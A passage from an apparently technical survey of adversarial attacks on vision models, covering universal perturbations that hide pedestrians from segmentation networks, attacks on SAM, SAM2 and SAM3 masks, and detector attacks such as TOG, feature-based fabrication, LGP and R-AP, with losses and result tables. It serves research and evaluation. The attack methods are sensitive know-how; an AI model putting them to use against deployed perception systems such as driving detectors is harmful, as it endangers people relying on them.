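| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Hiding more pedestrians damages more of the remaining map. Metzen and colleagues chose 0.9999 for their main tests. The next table gives the results for both kinds of target on the validation images, with the budget on the 0–255 scale. For the fixed map, the score is the share of pixels that received the target class.

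| Budget | Fixed map: pixels matching | Dynamic: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic: other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The fixed-map result at a budget of 10 is remarkable because a person still clearly sees the original street. The 60.9% at a budget of 2 overstates the attack's effect. Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so many pixels would match the target map without any attack, and Metzen and colleagues don't report how many.

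The fixed-map perturbation looks like its target map, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the map has buildings and fences. When the network receives the perturbation alone, its output is also close to the target map. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits these networks' tolerance of low contrast, a useful property that also lets a faint pattern outweigh the much stronger structures in the photograph.

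The dynamic attack misses some pedestrians in new images and damages the background. The misses come from overfitting, because at a budget of 10 the attack hid 100% of the pedestrian pixels in the training images but left 8% visible in new ones. To limit overfitting, Metzen and colleagues optimised a 512×512 tile and repeated it across the 1024×512 image, which halves the number of values to fit. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians but damaged the background more. The background damage doesn't come from overfitting, because it was about as bad on the training images (87% preserved). One fixed pattern apparently can't remove pedestrians wherever they appear without disturbing other things.

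### Scoring the changed and preserved pixels

A single score can be badly misleading for an attack like this, because overall agreement with the target can be higher when the attacker does nothing. Take an image of 100,000 pixels, 1,000 of which show pedestrians. Without an attack, the segmentation map already matches 99% of the dynamic target. At its average rates, the universal attack hides 92% of the pedestrian pixels (920) and preserves 86% of the others, altering 13,860. Even if all the hidden pixels get the intended class, the map then matches only about 86% of the target.

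Reporting separate percentages for changed and preserved pixels avoids this problem. It also makes the side effects of a universal perturbation clearer than "86% preserved" does. In this example, the attack alters about 15 background pixels for every pedestrian pixel it hides. The rates that Fischer and colleagues report for perturbations made for each image give a ratio of at most 3.5, though the comparison is rough because the two papers trained their own versions of the network. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the universal attack's maps look patchy and would probably make a careful observer suspicious.

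Both papers count a pedestrian pixel as hidden if it gets any other class. Their two percentages therefore count labeling a pedestrian as a car as a success, although an emergency braking system might stop for either. A third figure, the share of changed pixels that received the intended class, would show how much the attacker controls. Pixel counts also give large, nearby pedestrians more weight than distant ones, and the 8% of pixels still labeled as pedestrian could be scattered specks or one complete person.

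### Attacking the score itself

All these attacks use cross-entropy. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, introduced the substitute loss that did more damage than cross-entropy in Mao and colleagues' test on Cityscapes. They tried it on speech recognition, human pose estimation and segmentation. If $g(x, y)$ is the model's score for the correct output $y$, $\hat{y}$ is its actual prediction and $\ell$ is the task loss, such as one based on IoU, then

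$$\bar{\ell}_H = \mathbb{P}_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\, g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma \,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y).$$

The first factor is the probability that a standard normal random variable exceeds the gap between the two scores. It changes smoothly with the scores, so it provides the gradient that $\ell$ lacks. Because a probability is at most 1, Houdini never exceeds the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the wrong prediction's lead grows.

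The probability is 0.84 when the correct class trails by 1 and 0.999 when it trails by 3, while the slope falls from 0.24 to 0.004. Like the bounded losses in the previous section, Houdini therefore gives little weight to pixels that are already badly misclassified.

The task loss may contribute less than Cisse and colleagues claim. It enters the gradient only as a weight, and if it is one number for the whole map, the weight is the same for every pixel. The steps they describe have a fixed length, so a shared weight would cancel out. Some or all of Houdini's gain would then come from the first factor.

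The table compares Houdini with cross-entropy on Cityscapes, using a segmentation network called Dilation10. It gives the root mean square size of the perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Halfway" is the point where performance, measured by mIoU, has dropped by 50%, and "end" is convergence or 300 iterations.

| Attack | Halfway, cross-entropy | Halfway, Houdini | End, cross-entropy | End, Houdini |
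|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini halved the score with a perturbation about 30% smaller in the untargeted attack and 27% smaller in the targeted one. It had lost this advantage by the end of the targeted attack, although the paper's abstract claims less perceptible perturbations "in all cases". The slope may explain this. In a targeted attack, $y$ is the class that the attacker wants, and a pixel where that class is far behind the predicted one gets almost no gradient, even though it still has to change. Houdini would then convert the easy pixels with a small perturbation but have trouble with the rest.

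In the same table, the targeted perturbation was about twice as large as the untargeted one halfway through and three to four times as large at the end, with either loss. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the end points don't represent equal success. But one would expect a targeted attack to need a larger perturbation, since an untargeted attack can push each pixel towards whichever wrong class is easiest.

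Cisse and colleagues also made the network output the map of a different street and the outline of a minion, a cartoon character. They show these results as example images and do not report how many pixels matched the target.

Controlling the output also depends more on knowing the exact model than disrupting it does. Metzen and colleagues took the fixed-map perturbation made on their fully convolutional network and added it to images for PSPNet. PSPNet's IoU with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the attacker's map was only 9.5%. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* also notes that perturbations learned on different segmentation models look different and produce very different maps from the same photograph. The perturbations worked much better on new images than on a new model. On CamVid, another collection of street scenes, the unchanged fixed-map perturbation still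 turned 78% of pixels into the attacker's map, and the one made to hide pedestrians hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels while preserving 79.6% of the rest.

### Masks without labels

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object there. The mask has no class label, so an attacker can't relabel a pedestrian as pavement. SAM computes one value per pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the value is positive. An attacker can therefore remove a mask by making the values inside it negative, enlarge it by making the surrounding values positive, or do both to move it.

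In *Attack-SAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed masks by pushing every predicted mask value down to −10, a value typical of background. Their loss ignored values already below −10. They measured the IoU between the masks before and after the attack and averaged it over pairs of images and prompts. SAM researchers call this average mIoU, although there are no classes to average over. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced it from 1 to 0.05. When the loss didn't ignore values below −10, the average fell only to 0.16, because the loss pulled those values back up.

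Zhang and colleagues also enlarged a mask to fill the image, flipped and moved masks, and made SAM return a circle, a square or the outline of a cow from another photograph. Moving a mask was harder than copying it because the attack also had to erase the original. In one case, SAM returned a person's legs as intended when prompted on a dog, but part of the dog's mask remained. They report such leftovers, but give only examples for attacks other than mask removal. Scoring these attacks fairly would again require two numbers, one for the intended region and one for everything outside it.

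A low IoU with the original mask can't replace those numbers, because the mask could have vanished, moved or been inverted. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models (2024)* describes an attack with more limited control, in which the attacker chooses a region where SAM's segmentation fails.

### One perturbation and many prompts

The attacker often won't know where the user will click. When Zhang and colleagues made a perturbation for one point and tested it with another, the average IoU was 0.42. Attacking 100 points together reduced this to 0.12, and attacking 400 reduced it to 0.10.

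In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) made a perturbation that is also universal across images. For each training image, they merged SAM's masks for ten random prompts into one target, then pushed the values down for the objects and up for the background. They also altered the image's fine texture, on which SAM relies heavily. A hundred images were enough to make the perturbation, with a budget of 10/255.

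The mIoU values for SAM below are averages of their results over four datasets used to make the perturbation and four used to test it. This time, mIoU is measured against human or dataset annotations.

| Perturbation | Tested with points | Tested with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Made with points | 4.4% | 39.7% |
| Made with boxes | 9.4% | 10.4% |

DarkSAM perturbations made with box prompts also worked when SAM was prompted with points. Perturbations made with point prompts transferred less well, and SAM still kept about half its score when prompted with boxes. The paper's claim that DarkSAM works "under any form of prompt" is therefore too strong for perturbations made with points.

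### SAM2 and SAM3

DarkSAM works poorly against SAM's successors. SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user prompts it on the first frame, and it tracks the object using a memory of earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM lowered SAM's score by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. They attribute much of the difference to the stored prompt and the memory. These can't be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM also left SAM2 with an mIoU of 53% to 64% on single images, where memory shouldn't help. They also mention better training data and a better architecture, either of which may matter more.

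Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, mainly disrupts the features that SAM2 computes from the image before it uses the prompt. It also drives the features of consecutive frames apart and uses random prompts from across the frame. At 10/255, a single perturbation reduced the average mIoU on video to 37.7%, while the best of the older attacks reduced it to 49.0%. Clean scores averaged above 76% across the video and image tests. These perturbations were made and tested with point prompts. When UAP-SAM2 used box prompts to make them, the score under point prompts was 47.8%. The damage is serious, but much less than DarkSAM's near-total removal of masks on the original SAM.

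SAM3 accepts a phrase such as "red car" and returns a mask for every matching object. It multiplies each candidate's own score by a presence score, an estimate of whether the image contains the concept at all. Lowering the presence score far enough can therefore remove every mask. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a candidate scoring 0.9 is dropped if the presence score falls to 0.5, because the product is 0.45.

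*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) combines an attack on this product with losses that shrink and displace the masks and disturb the image features. At 8/255, one perturbation made from 100 images cut average precision for masks from 59.4% to 18.7% across five datasets. DarkSAM had no effect on SAM3, and UAP-SAM2 lowered precision only to 56.8%. GRAT, an older attack on SAM, lowered it to 21.8% when adapted to the same setting, so the design specific to SAM3 added only about three points.

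In Wang and colleagues' tests, targeting the presence score alone left precision at 57.3%, while targeting only the candidates' scores reduced it to 37.5%. These results don't support their claim that the presence score is a critical weakness. Using four phrases per training image instead of one to make the perturbation lowered precision from 46.0% to 18.7%. Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 removed nearly all of the effect.

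*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation (2026)* studies a broader attack, in which a single perturbation is meant to stop SAM3 from segmenting objects in video under text, point and box prompts. Like UAP-SAM2 and Wang and colleagues' attack, it aims to make segmentation fail, without choosing what the model returns instead. Wang and colleagues did not study attacks that make SAM3 find a concept that isn't in the image, which they describe as a separate threat.

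## How are objects made to vanish, appear or change label?

A detector returns a list of objects, so an attacker can try to delete an entry, add one or change a label. The attacker usually takes the loss that trained the detector, replaces the true list of objects with a false one, and runs PGD on the image.

### The training loss, term by term

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks in this way and wrote it out for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector. (TOG stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient".) YOLOv3 computes a large number of candidate boxes for each image. Candidate $i$ has an objectness score $\hat C_i$, a position and size $\hat b_i$, and a probability $\hat p_i^c$ for each class $c$. Training makes one candidate responsible for each real object, depending on where the object's centre lies and how well the anchors overlap it. Let $m_i$ be 1 if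 candidate $i$ is responsible for an object and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_i m_i\big(-\log \hat C_i\big)}_{\text{objectness}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{noobj}}\underbrace{\sum_i (1-m_i)\big(-\log(1-\hat C_i)\big)}_{\text{no object}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{loc}}\underbrace{\sum_i m_i\, d(b_i,\hat b_i)}_{\text{box}} + \underbrace{\sum_i m_i\sum_c \ell(p_i^c,\hat p_i^c)}_{\text{class}}.$$

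The objectness term grows when the detector misses a real object, and the no-object term grows when it predicts an object in an empty candidate. The box term $d$ is the sum of the squared errors in the centre coordinates and in the square roots of the width and height. The class term $\ell$ is a binary cross-entropy for each class. The two constants $\lambda$ weight the no-object and box terms.

In training, $m_i$, $b_i$ and $p_i$ come from human labels. TOG takes them from whatever list the attacker wants.

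### Three ways to falsify the list

For a vanishing attack, the false list is empty, so every $m_i$ is zero. The objectness, box and class terms drop out, and only the no-object term remains. Its derivative with respect to candidate $i$'s objectness logit is proportional to $\hat C_i$. A candidate at 0.9 therefore gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.01, which concentrates the attack on the boxes not yet removed. In an untargeted segmentation attack, by contrast, cross-entropy gives more weight to pixels that are already misclassified.

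Chow and colleagues published two versions of the fabrication attack. In the April 2020 version, the list is the detector's own output on the clean image, and the attacker raises the loss against it instead of lowering it. This raises the objectness of all the empty candidates, but it also lowers the objectness of the real objects, shifts their boxes and disrupts their labels. The attack is nearly the same as the group's untargeted attack, described that July in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, which raises the full loss against the list of real objects.

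The July version of fabrication uses only the objectness part of the loss and raises it against an empty list, so the objectness of every candidate goes up, including those on real objects. (The July version of vanishing also uses only the objectness part, while the April version uses the full loss. For YOLOv3 that makes no difference, because the other terms are zero when the list is empty.)

The gradient of the July fabrication loss favours candidates that the detector already reports. The weight is still $\hat C_i$, although the attacker now wants the score to rise, so a candidate at 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.01. Lowering $-\log \hat C_i$ for every candidate would give a weight of $1-\hat C_i$ and favour candidates that the detector doesn't yet report.

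To make a detector mislabel objects, the attacker takes its output on the clean image, changes the labels, and perturbs the image to lower the full loss against this altered output. The box and objectness terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes their labels. The attacker can also change just one label. In one example, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still finds the person or car elsewhere in the picture. In their main tests, Chow and colleagues changed every label to either the most likely wrong class or the least likely class.

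### Results for TOG

Chow and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, which is about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and ten steps of about 2 each. They attacked two versions of YOLOv3, with Darknet-53 and MobileNet backbones, and two versions of SSD, with input images 300 and 512 pixels square. The table gives mAP in percent on all 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images or 5,000 COCO images.

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely wrong label | Least likely label | Universal |
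|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

The July version of fabrication lowered mAP further, to 0.50% for SSD512 and 1.46% for YOLOv3 on COCO, although it is no longer designed to hide the real objects. In the same paper, vanishing cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 67.37% to 0.14%, and fabrication cut it to 1.24%.

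In an untargeted test on that Faster R-CNN, TOG reduced mAP to 2.64% and DAG reduced it to 3.56%. TOG took about a fifth as long as DAG, but its perturbations were much less subtle, with nearly 30 times the $L_2$ norm.

The last column of the table shows results for a single perturbation that makes objects vanish from any image. To build it, the attacker goes through 12,800 training images 50 times. For each image, they add the current perturbation to the image, compute a small further change that helps objects vanish, add it to the perturbation and clip the updated perturbation to the budget. This took eight hours for YOLOv3 with MobileNet. Applying the finished perturbation to a new image took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 370 milliseconds for a vanishing attack tailored to that image.

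The universal perturbation is clearly weaker than the tailored ones, and SSD512 kept more than half its mAP against it. Making the perturbation requires a detector's gradients, but Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker needs no access to the detector once the perturbation exists. Every score in that column comes from the detector on which they made the perturbation, and they tried transfer to other detectors only on an example image.

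### Why mAP describes phantoms poorly

Suppose a small test set contains two dogs. The detector finds both, with confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so average precision for dogs is 1.0. An attack then adds ten false dog detections.

If the phantoms have a confidence of 0.3, they rank below both real dogs. Average precision stays at 1.0 because precision is still 1 when the last real dog is counted. But a system that acts on every box with a confidence above 0.25 would treat the image as containing twelve dogs.

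If the phantoms have a confidence of 0.95, they push the real dogs down to 11th and 12th in the list, where precision is 1/11 and 2/12. The usual interpolated version of average precision takes, at each level of recall, the best precision at that level or any higher one. That is 2/12 at every level here, so average precision falls to about 0.17. If the phantoms had a confidence of 0.85, between the two real dogs, it would be about 0.58.

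The same ten phantoms can therefore leave the score unchanged or cut it by five sixths, depending only on whether they rank above the real objects. Each class has its own ranking, so ten phantom cars with confidence 0.95 would leave average precision for dogs at 1.0.

Average precision can also stay high after a successful vanishing attack, because it depends on how the boxes are ranked. If the attack lowers the two dogs' confidence scores from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.09 and 0.08, any system with an ordinary confidence threshold reports no dogs. But an evaluation that keeps all boxes still ranks the two dogs first and second, and gives an average precision of 1.0. If the evaluation drops boxes that score below 0.1, the average precision is zero.

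It is better to measure each goal directly, at the confidence threshold the system would use. For vanishing, a natural measure is the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* defines a similar success rate as the share of original boxes that no box covers after the attack. Nguyen and colleagues list two "blind degrees", the share of images where the detector still finds anything and the average number of objects it finds per image.

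For fabrication, the number of false boxes per image is probably the most useful measure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the false positive rate, but this requires a count of true negatives, and nearly every possible box in an image is a true negative. The success rate in the July paper is the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before the attack. A single extra box therefore counts as a success, but an attack that hides three real objects and adds three false ones counts as a failure because the total stays the same.

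Mislabelling succeeds if a box stays in place and gets the intended label. This needs its own measure because mAP falls in the same way for any wrong class. In the first table, targeting the least likely label leaves a lower mAP on all five detectors than targeting the most likely wrong label. But it produced the intended label less reliably in the July tests on PASCAL VOC, where fewer than 80% of objects got that label, although nearly all got some wrong label.

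### Placing a chosen phantom

TOG's fabrication attack makes a detector report many objects that aren't there, and the attacker doesn't choose their classes or positions. This may be enough to confuse the detector or slow it down with too many boxes, but an attacker who wants it to report a single pedestrian on an empty road needs more control.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, obtained some of it by attacking the features inside the detector. The attacker picks a guide image that contains, say, a dog, and perturbs the victim image until the detector's features for it resemble those of the guide image. If $v_i$ is channel $i$ of the feature map, which has height $H$ and width $W$, the loss to minimise is

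$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \big\| w_i \odot \big(v_i^{\mathrm{adv}} - v_i^{\mathrm{guide}}\big)\big\|_2^2, \qquad w_i = w_i^{c}\,\max\big(v_i^{\mathrm{guide}},\,0\big).$$

The number $w_i^c$ is the average gradient of the detector's confidence in "dog" with respect to channel $i$, set to zero if negative. The weights are therefore larger for channels that raise the confidence in "dog", and within each channel they are larger at positions with strong features, which are usually on objects. Without any weights, the attack would also copy the guide image's background. Using both weights raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 26.3% to 42.1%.

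The victim image doesn't need to contain any objects, which is an advantage over mislabelling. Since the loss compares the two feature maps position by position, the phantom should appear where the dog stands in the guide image, and an attacker could presumably move it by shifting that image. However, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports the chosen object with a confidence above 0.5, and they give no score for how close the phantom is to the intended place.

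They tested 1,000 COCO images with eight target classes and 1,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K with six. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice that of TOG, and each attack ran for 80 steps. For comparison, they modified TOG and CAA, a mislabelling attack that uses context, so that both would fabricate a chosen object. The table shows success rates.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | YOLOv5, BDD100K |
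|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TOG | 17.2% | 0.2% | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Modified CAA | 21.6% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Feature attack | 42.1% | 99.8% | 90.5% | 98.3% |

The feature attack works extremely well on YOLOv5, but its lead over the older attacks is probably exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues also tested a universal version of each attack, which uses one perturbation for all 1,000 images. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, the universal version of the modified TOG succeeded 23.9% of the time, more often than the version tailored to each image. A well-tuned tailored attack should succeed at least as often as the universal one, because it could always use the same perturbation. The feature attack has the same problem for some classes. Its universal perturbation for "car" succeeded on 57.2% of images and its tailored ones on only 35.9%, so a better optimiser might raise its success rates too.

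The budget also matters a lot for Faster R-CNN. At TOG's budget of 8, the feature attack's success rate on COCO was 8.0% for Faster R-CNN and 96.1% for YOLOv5. At a budget of 4, the rates fell to 0.8% and 48.3%.

The universal perturbations succeeded 42.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 78.8% on YOLOv5 when tested on 200 COCO images not used to make them. The rates for BDD100K were higher, at 89.3% and 97.4%, perhaps because driving scenes look alike. Enhancing the contrast of the perturbations reveals a faint outline of the target object.

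### Hiding objects one by one

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents LGP, an attack that aims to make objects vanish individually. "Controllable" refers to where the perturbation sits and how strong it is there. LGP doesn't let the attacker place phantom objects or choose labels.

LGP assigns ten candidate boxes to each real object, five chosen for their overlap with it and five for their confidence, so objects with hundreds of candidates can't outweigh those with only a few. Because the detector's candidates change as the image changes, LGP finds the current boxes that best match the assigned ones at each step.

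The loss pushes each selected box towards "background", changes its size and moves it away from the object. On Faster R-CNN, attacking the class alone reduced mAP to 10.2%. Attacking class and size reduced it to 4.4%, and attacking class, size and position reduced it to 2.4%. Some of the further drop may come from stronger perturbations, because a measure of visible difference from the original images also roughly doubled.

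LGP penalises changes to the image instead of setting a fixed budget. The penalty is lower near the centres of objects that the detector still finds, and returns to full strength once an object is hidden. Li and colleagues also erased the perturbation outside the objects. For Oriented R-CNN, a detector for aerial photographs, this raised mAP under LGP from 4.0% to 19.0%, and under a PGD attack on box positions from 10.0% to 54.4%. So even when an attack is aimed at objects, much of its effect comes from changing the pixels around them, which fits the earlier evidence that detectors rely on context.

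With the same settings for every detector, LGP cut mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 51.0% to 1.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 60.7% to 12.3% for Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. Li and colleagues also counted boxes, which is a better measure of a vanishing attack. Deformable DETR's count over the test set fell from about 70,000 to 24,500, roughly a third of the original, while Faster R-CNN's fell to about a tenth.

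These tests hide every object in the picture, but an attacker may want to hide only one. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this by changing pixels along the object's outline. In one example, after 2% of the pixels in a woman's area were changed, DETR no longer detected her but still found the other objects. Across nine detectors, the attack needed fewer than 5% of the pixels in the object's area. The attack limits the number of pixels changed (an $L_0$ limit), so the change to each pixel can be large.

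They chose the outline after comparing what perturbations on it, inside the object and outside the object each contributed to an attack. The outline contributed most for all nine detectors, but often by a small margin. For YOLOv3, the outline scored 31.1 on their scale from 0 to 100, the inside 30.7 and the outside 8.7.

### A rerun with much weaker results

In the 2025 version of their survey, Nguyen and colleagues reran TOG on 5,000 COCO images with ten steps and a budget of 10/255. The vanishing attack lowered mAP by only 30.8% for Faster R-CNN and 39.2% for YOLOv3. The table compares these results with others for the same attack.

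| Test of TOG vanishing | Detector and dataset | Budget (0–255) | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, April 2020 | YOLOv3, COCO | 8 | 54.89 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Same group, July 2020 | YOLOv3, COCO | 8 | 54.16 | 0.41 | 99% |
| Same group, July 2020 | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16), VOC | 8 | 67.37 | 0.14 | 99.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50), COCO | 16 | 51.0 | 3.3 | 94% |
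| Nguyen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50), COCO | 10 | 58.1 | 40.2 | 30.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | YOLOv3, COCO | 10 | 52.8 | 32.1 | 39.2% |

The YOLOv3 results are the most comparable. Nguyen and colleagues used the same backbone and number of steps as Chow and colleagues, with a slightly larger perturbation budget. The detector still kept about 60% of its score, compared with 1% in Chow and colleagues' tests, so the budget can't explain the difference.

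Different model weights might explain some of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used weights from MMDetection, a library of detectors, and they note that two libraries can supply different weights for the same architecture. But Li and colleagues also used models from MMDetection, and in their test TOG removed nearly all of Faster R-CNN's mAP.

Scoring could matter more. The clean scores of 58.1% and 52.8% look like scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which would make them comparable with the other scores in the table, although the survey defines mAP as an average over several thresholds. The treatment of boxes with very low confidence may be a bigger problem. If the survey's evaluation kept these boxes and the original one dropped them, an attack that pushed every real object below the reporting threshold could look like a success in the original paper and a partial failure in the survey,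 as in the example with the two dogs.

This would also fit another of the survey's results. TOG's untargeted attack, which can rank false boxes above the real ones, lowered mAP by about 56% for Faster R-CNN and about 60% for YOLOv3, much more than vanishing did. But scoring probably doesn't explain everything, because the untargeted attack was also weak compared with the July 2020 tests, where it lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO by 94%.

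The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the code. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG from TensorFlow in PyTorch, following the original paper's description, and warn that their results may differ from the published ones. Their image quality figures suggest that the two versions of the attack did differ. The original TOG starts from the clean image and changes each value by about 2 units per step, but the survey's perturbations averaged well above that after a single step. The survey's version may have started from random noise or used larger steps.

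The survey's perturbations were also larger on average than those Li and colleagues made with TOG, despite the smaller budget. For vanishing on Faster R-CNN, the survey reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.2 decibels, while Li and colleagues report 39.2 on a slightly stricter version of the same measure. Higher values mean smaller changes, so the gap of 7 decibels means the survey's typical change was more than twice as large. Since these larger perturbations did far less damage, the results suggest that the survey's attack was badly aimed rather than that the detector resisted it.

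The rerun is therefore weak evidence that detectors can withstand vanishing attacks. Separating the effects of the implementation and the evaluation would require running the original code on the survey's models and scoring the results both with and without the low-confidence boxes. In the survey's comparison of attacks, TOG's untargeted attack lowered mAP the most, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that some of the attacks weren't designed to lower mAP. Their transfer tests used a different attack, EBAD, so the doubts about the TOG code don't apply to those tests.

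## What happens when the attack targets region proposals?

TOG changes a detector's final boxes and labels. In a two-stage detector, an attacker can also target an earlier step, the region proposal network (RPN). The second stage only classifies what the RPN passes on. If none of the RPN's 300 proposals covers the dog, the detector can't report the dog, however good its classifier is.

The RPN also looks simpler to attack than the classifier. It gives each anchor box one objectness score, whatever the class, so the attacker doesn't have to choose wrong labels. Many models contain an RPN, including the detector R-FCN and the instance segmentation models Mask R-CNN and FCIS, which output a separate mask for each object. A perturbation that disabled one RPN might disable the others too.

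But it may be hard to keep useful proposals from reaching the second stage. Faster R-CNN ranks proposals by score and keeps the top 300, with no fixed score threshold. Suppose an attack lowers every box around the dog from 0.99 to 0.3. If fewer than 300 other boxes score above 0.3, the best dog box still gets through. The second stage also adjusts the position of each box, so a proposal can be slightly off and still be useful. And although these models share the RPN design, each has its own RPN weights, trained on top of its own backbone.

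### The two losses of R-AP

In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced R-AP, which attacks only the RPN. (They are not the group behind LGP.) R-AP attacks only "positive" proposals, which have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and an objectness score above 0.4. DAG selects its proposals by a similar rule, but attacks the classes that the second stage assigns to them.

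Let $z_j$ be 1 if proposal $j$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be its objectness score. R-AP minimises the sum of two losses, the first of which is the label loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j.$$

Lowering this loss lowers the scores of the positive proposals. Its derivative with respect to a proposal's objectness logit is $1 - s_j$, so a proposal with a score of 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of one at 0.99. This makes the loss a poor choice for hiding objects, because the proposals most likely to reach the second stage get the least weight. TOG's vanishing loss uses a weight of $s_j$ instead, so the highest-scoring proposals get the most weight.

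The shape loss attacks the four corrections that the RPN applies to each anchor:

$$L_{\mathrm{shape}} = \sum_j z_j\left[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\right], \qquad \tau = 10^5.$$

A normal correction is a small number such as 0.25. A correction of 100,000 would move a 128-pixel anchor 12.8 million pixels. No RPN will output that, so $\tau$ really only sets a direction. Expanding one of the squares gives

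$$(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 = \Delta x_j^2 - 2\tau\,\Delta x_j + \tau^2,$$

and for ordinary corrections the middle term is the only one that matters to the gradient. The attack therefore pushes every positive box to the right and down and makes it larger, with nearly equal force on each. Using one direction for all boxes probably reduces the conflict between neighbouring proposals.

Because $\tau$ is so large, the shape loss has a derivative of about 200,000 with respect to each correction, while the label loss has a derivative of at most 0.6 with respect to each objectness logit. R-AP adds the two losses without weights, and the paper doesn't discuss the imbalance. Unless the objectness logits are vastly more sensitive to the image than the corrections are, the label loss contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and R-AP as published is mainly an attack on box shapes.

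At each step, R-AP scales the gradient to an $L_2$ length of 30 and subtracts it from the image. It stops after 210 steps, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the image quality falls below 30 decibels. The quality measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change, here in the brightness of each pixel. At 30 decibels, the root mean square change is about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Li and colleagues chose this limit because lossy image compression typically gives between 30 and 50. Unlike an $L_\infty$ budget of 8, it doesn't restrict the change to any single pixel.

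In practice the limit had no effect. The 210 steps, each with an $L_2$ length of 30, can add up to at most 6,300, which keeps a 640×480 image above 30 decibels even if every step points the same way. Li and colleagues report that every run stayed above the limit and used all 210 steps, so R-AP apparently never ran out of positive proposals, even on detectors whose results it ruined.

### Six detectors, five perturbations

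The tests used 3,000 COCO images and six detectors: five Faster R-CNN models with different backbones, and R-FCN. Li and colleagues generated a perturbation using the RPN of each Faster R-CNN model and tested it on all six detectors. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last row uses the sum of all five perturbations, multiplied by 0.5.

| Perturbation made on | VGG-16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
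|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Random noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
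| Half the sum of all five | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

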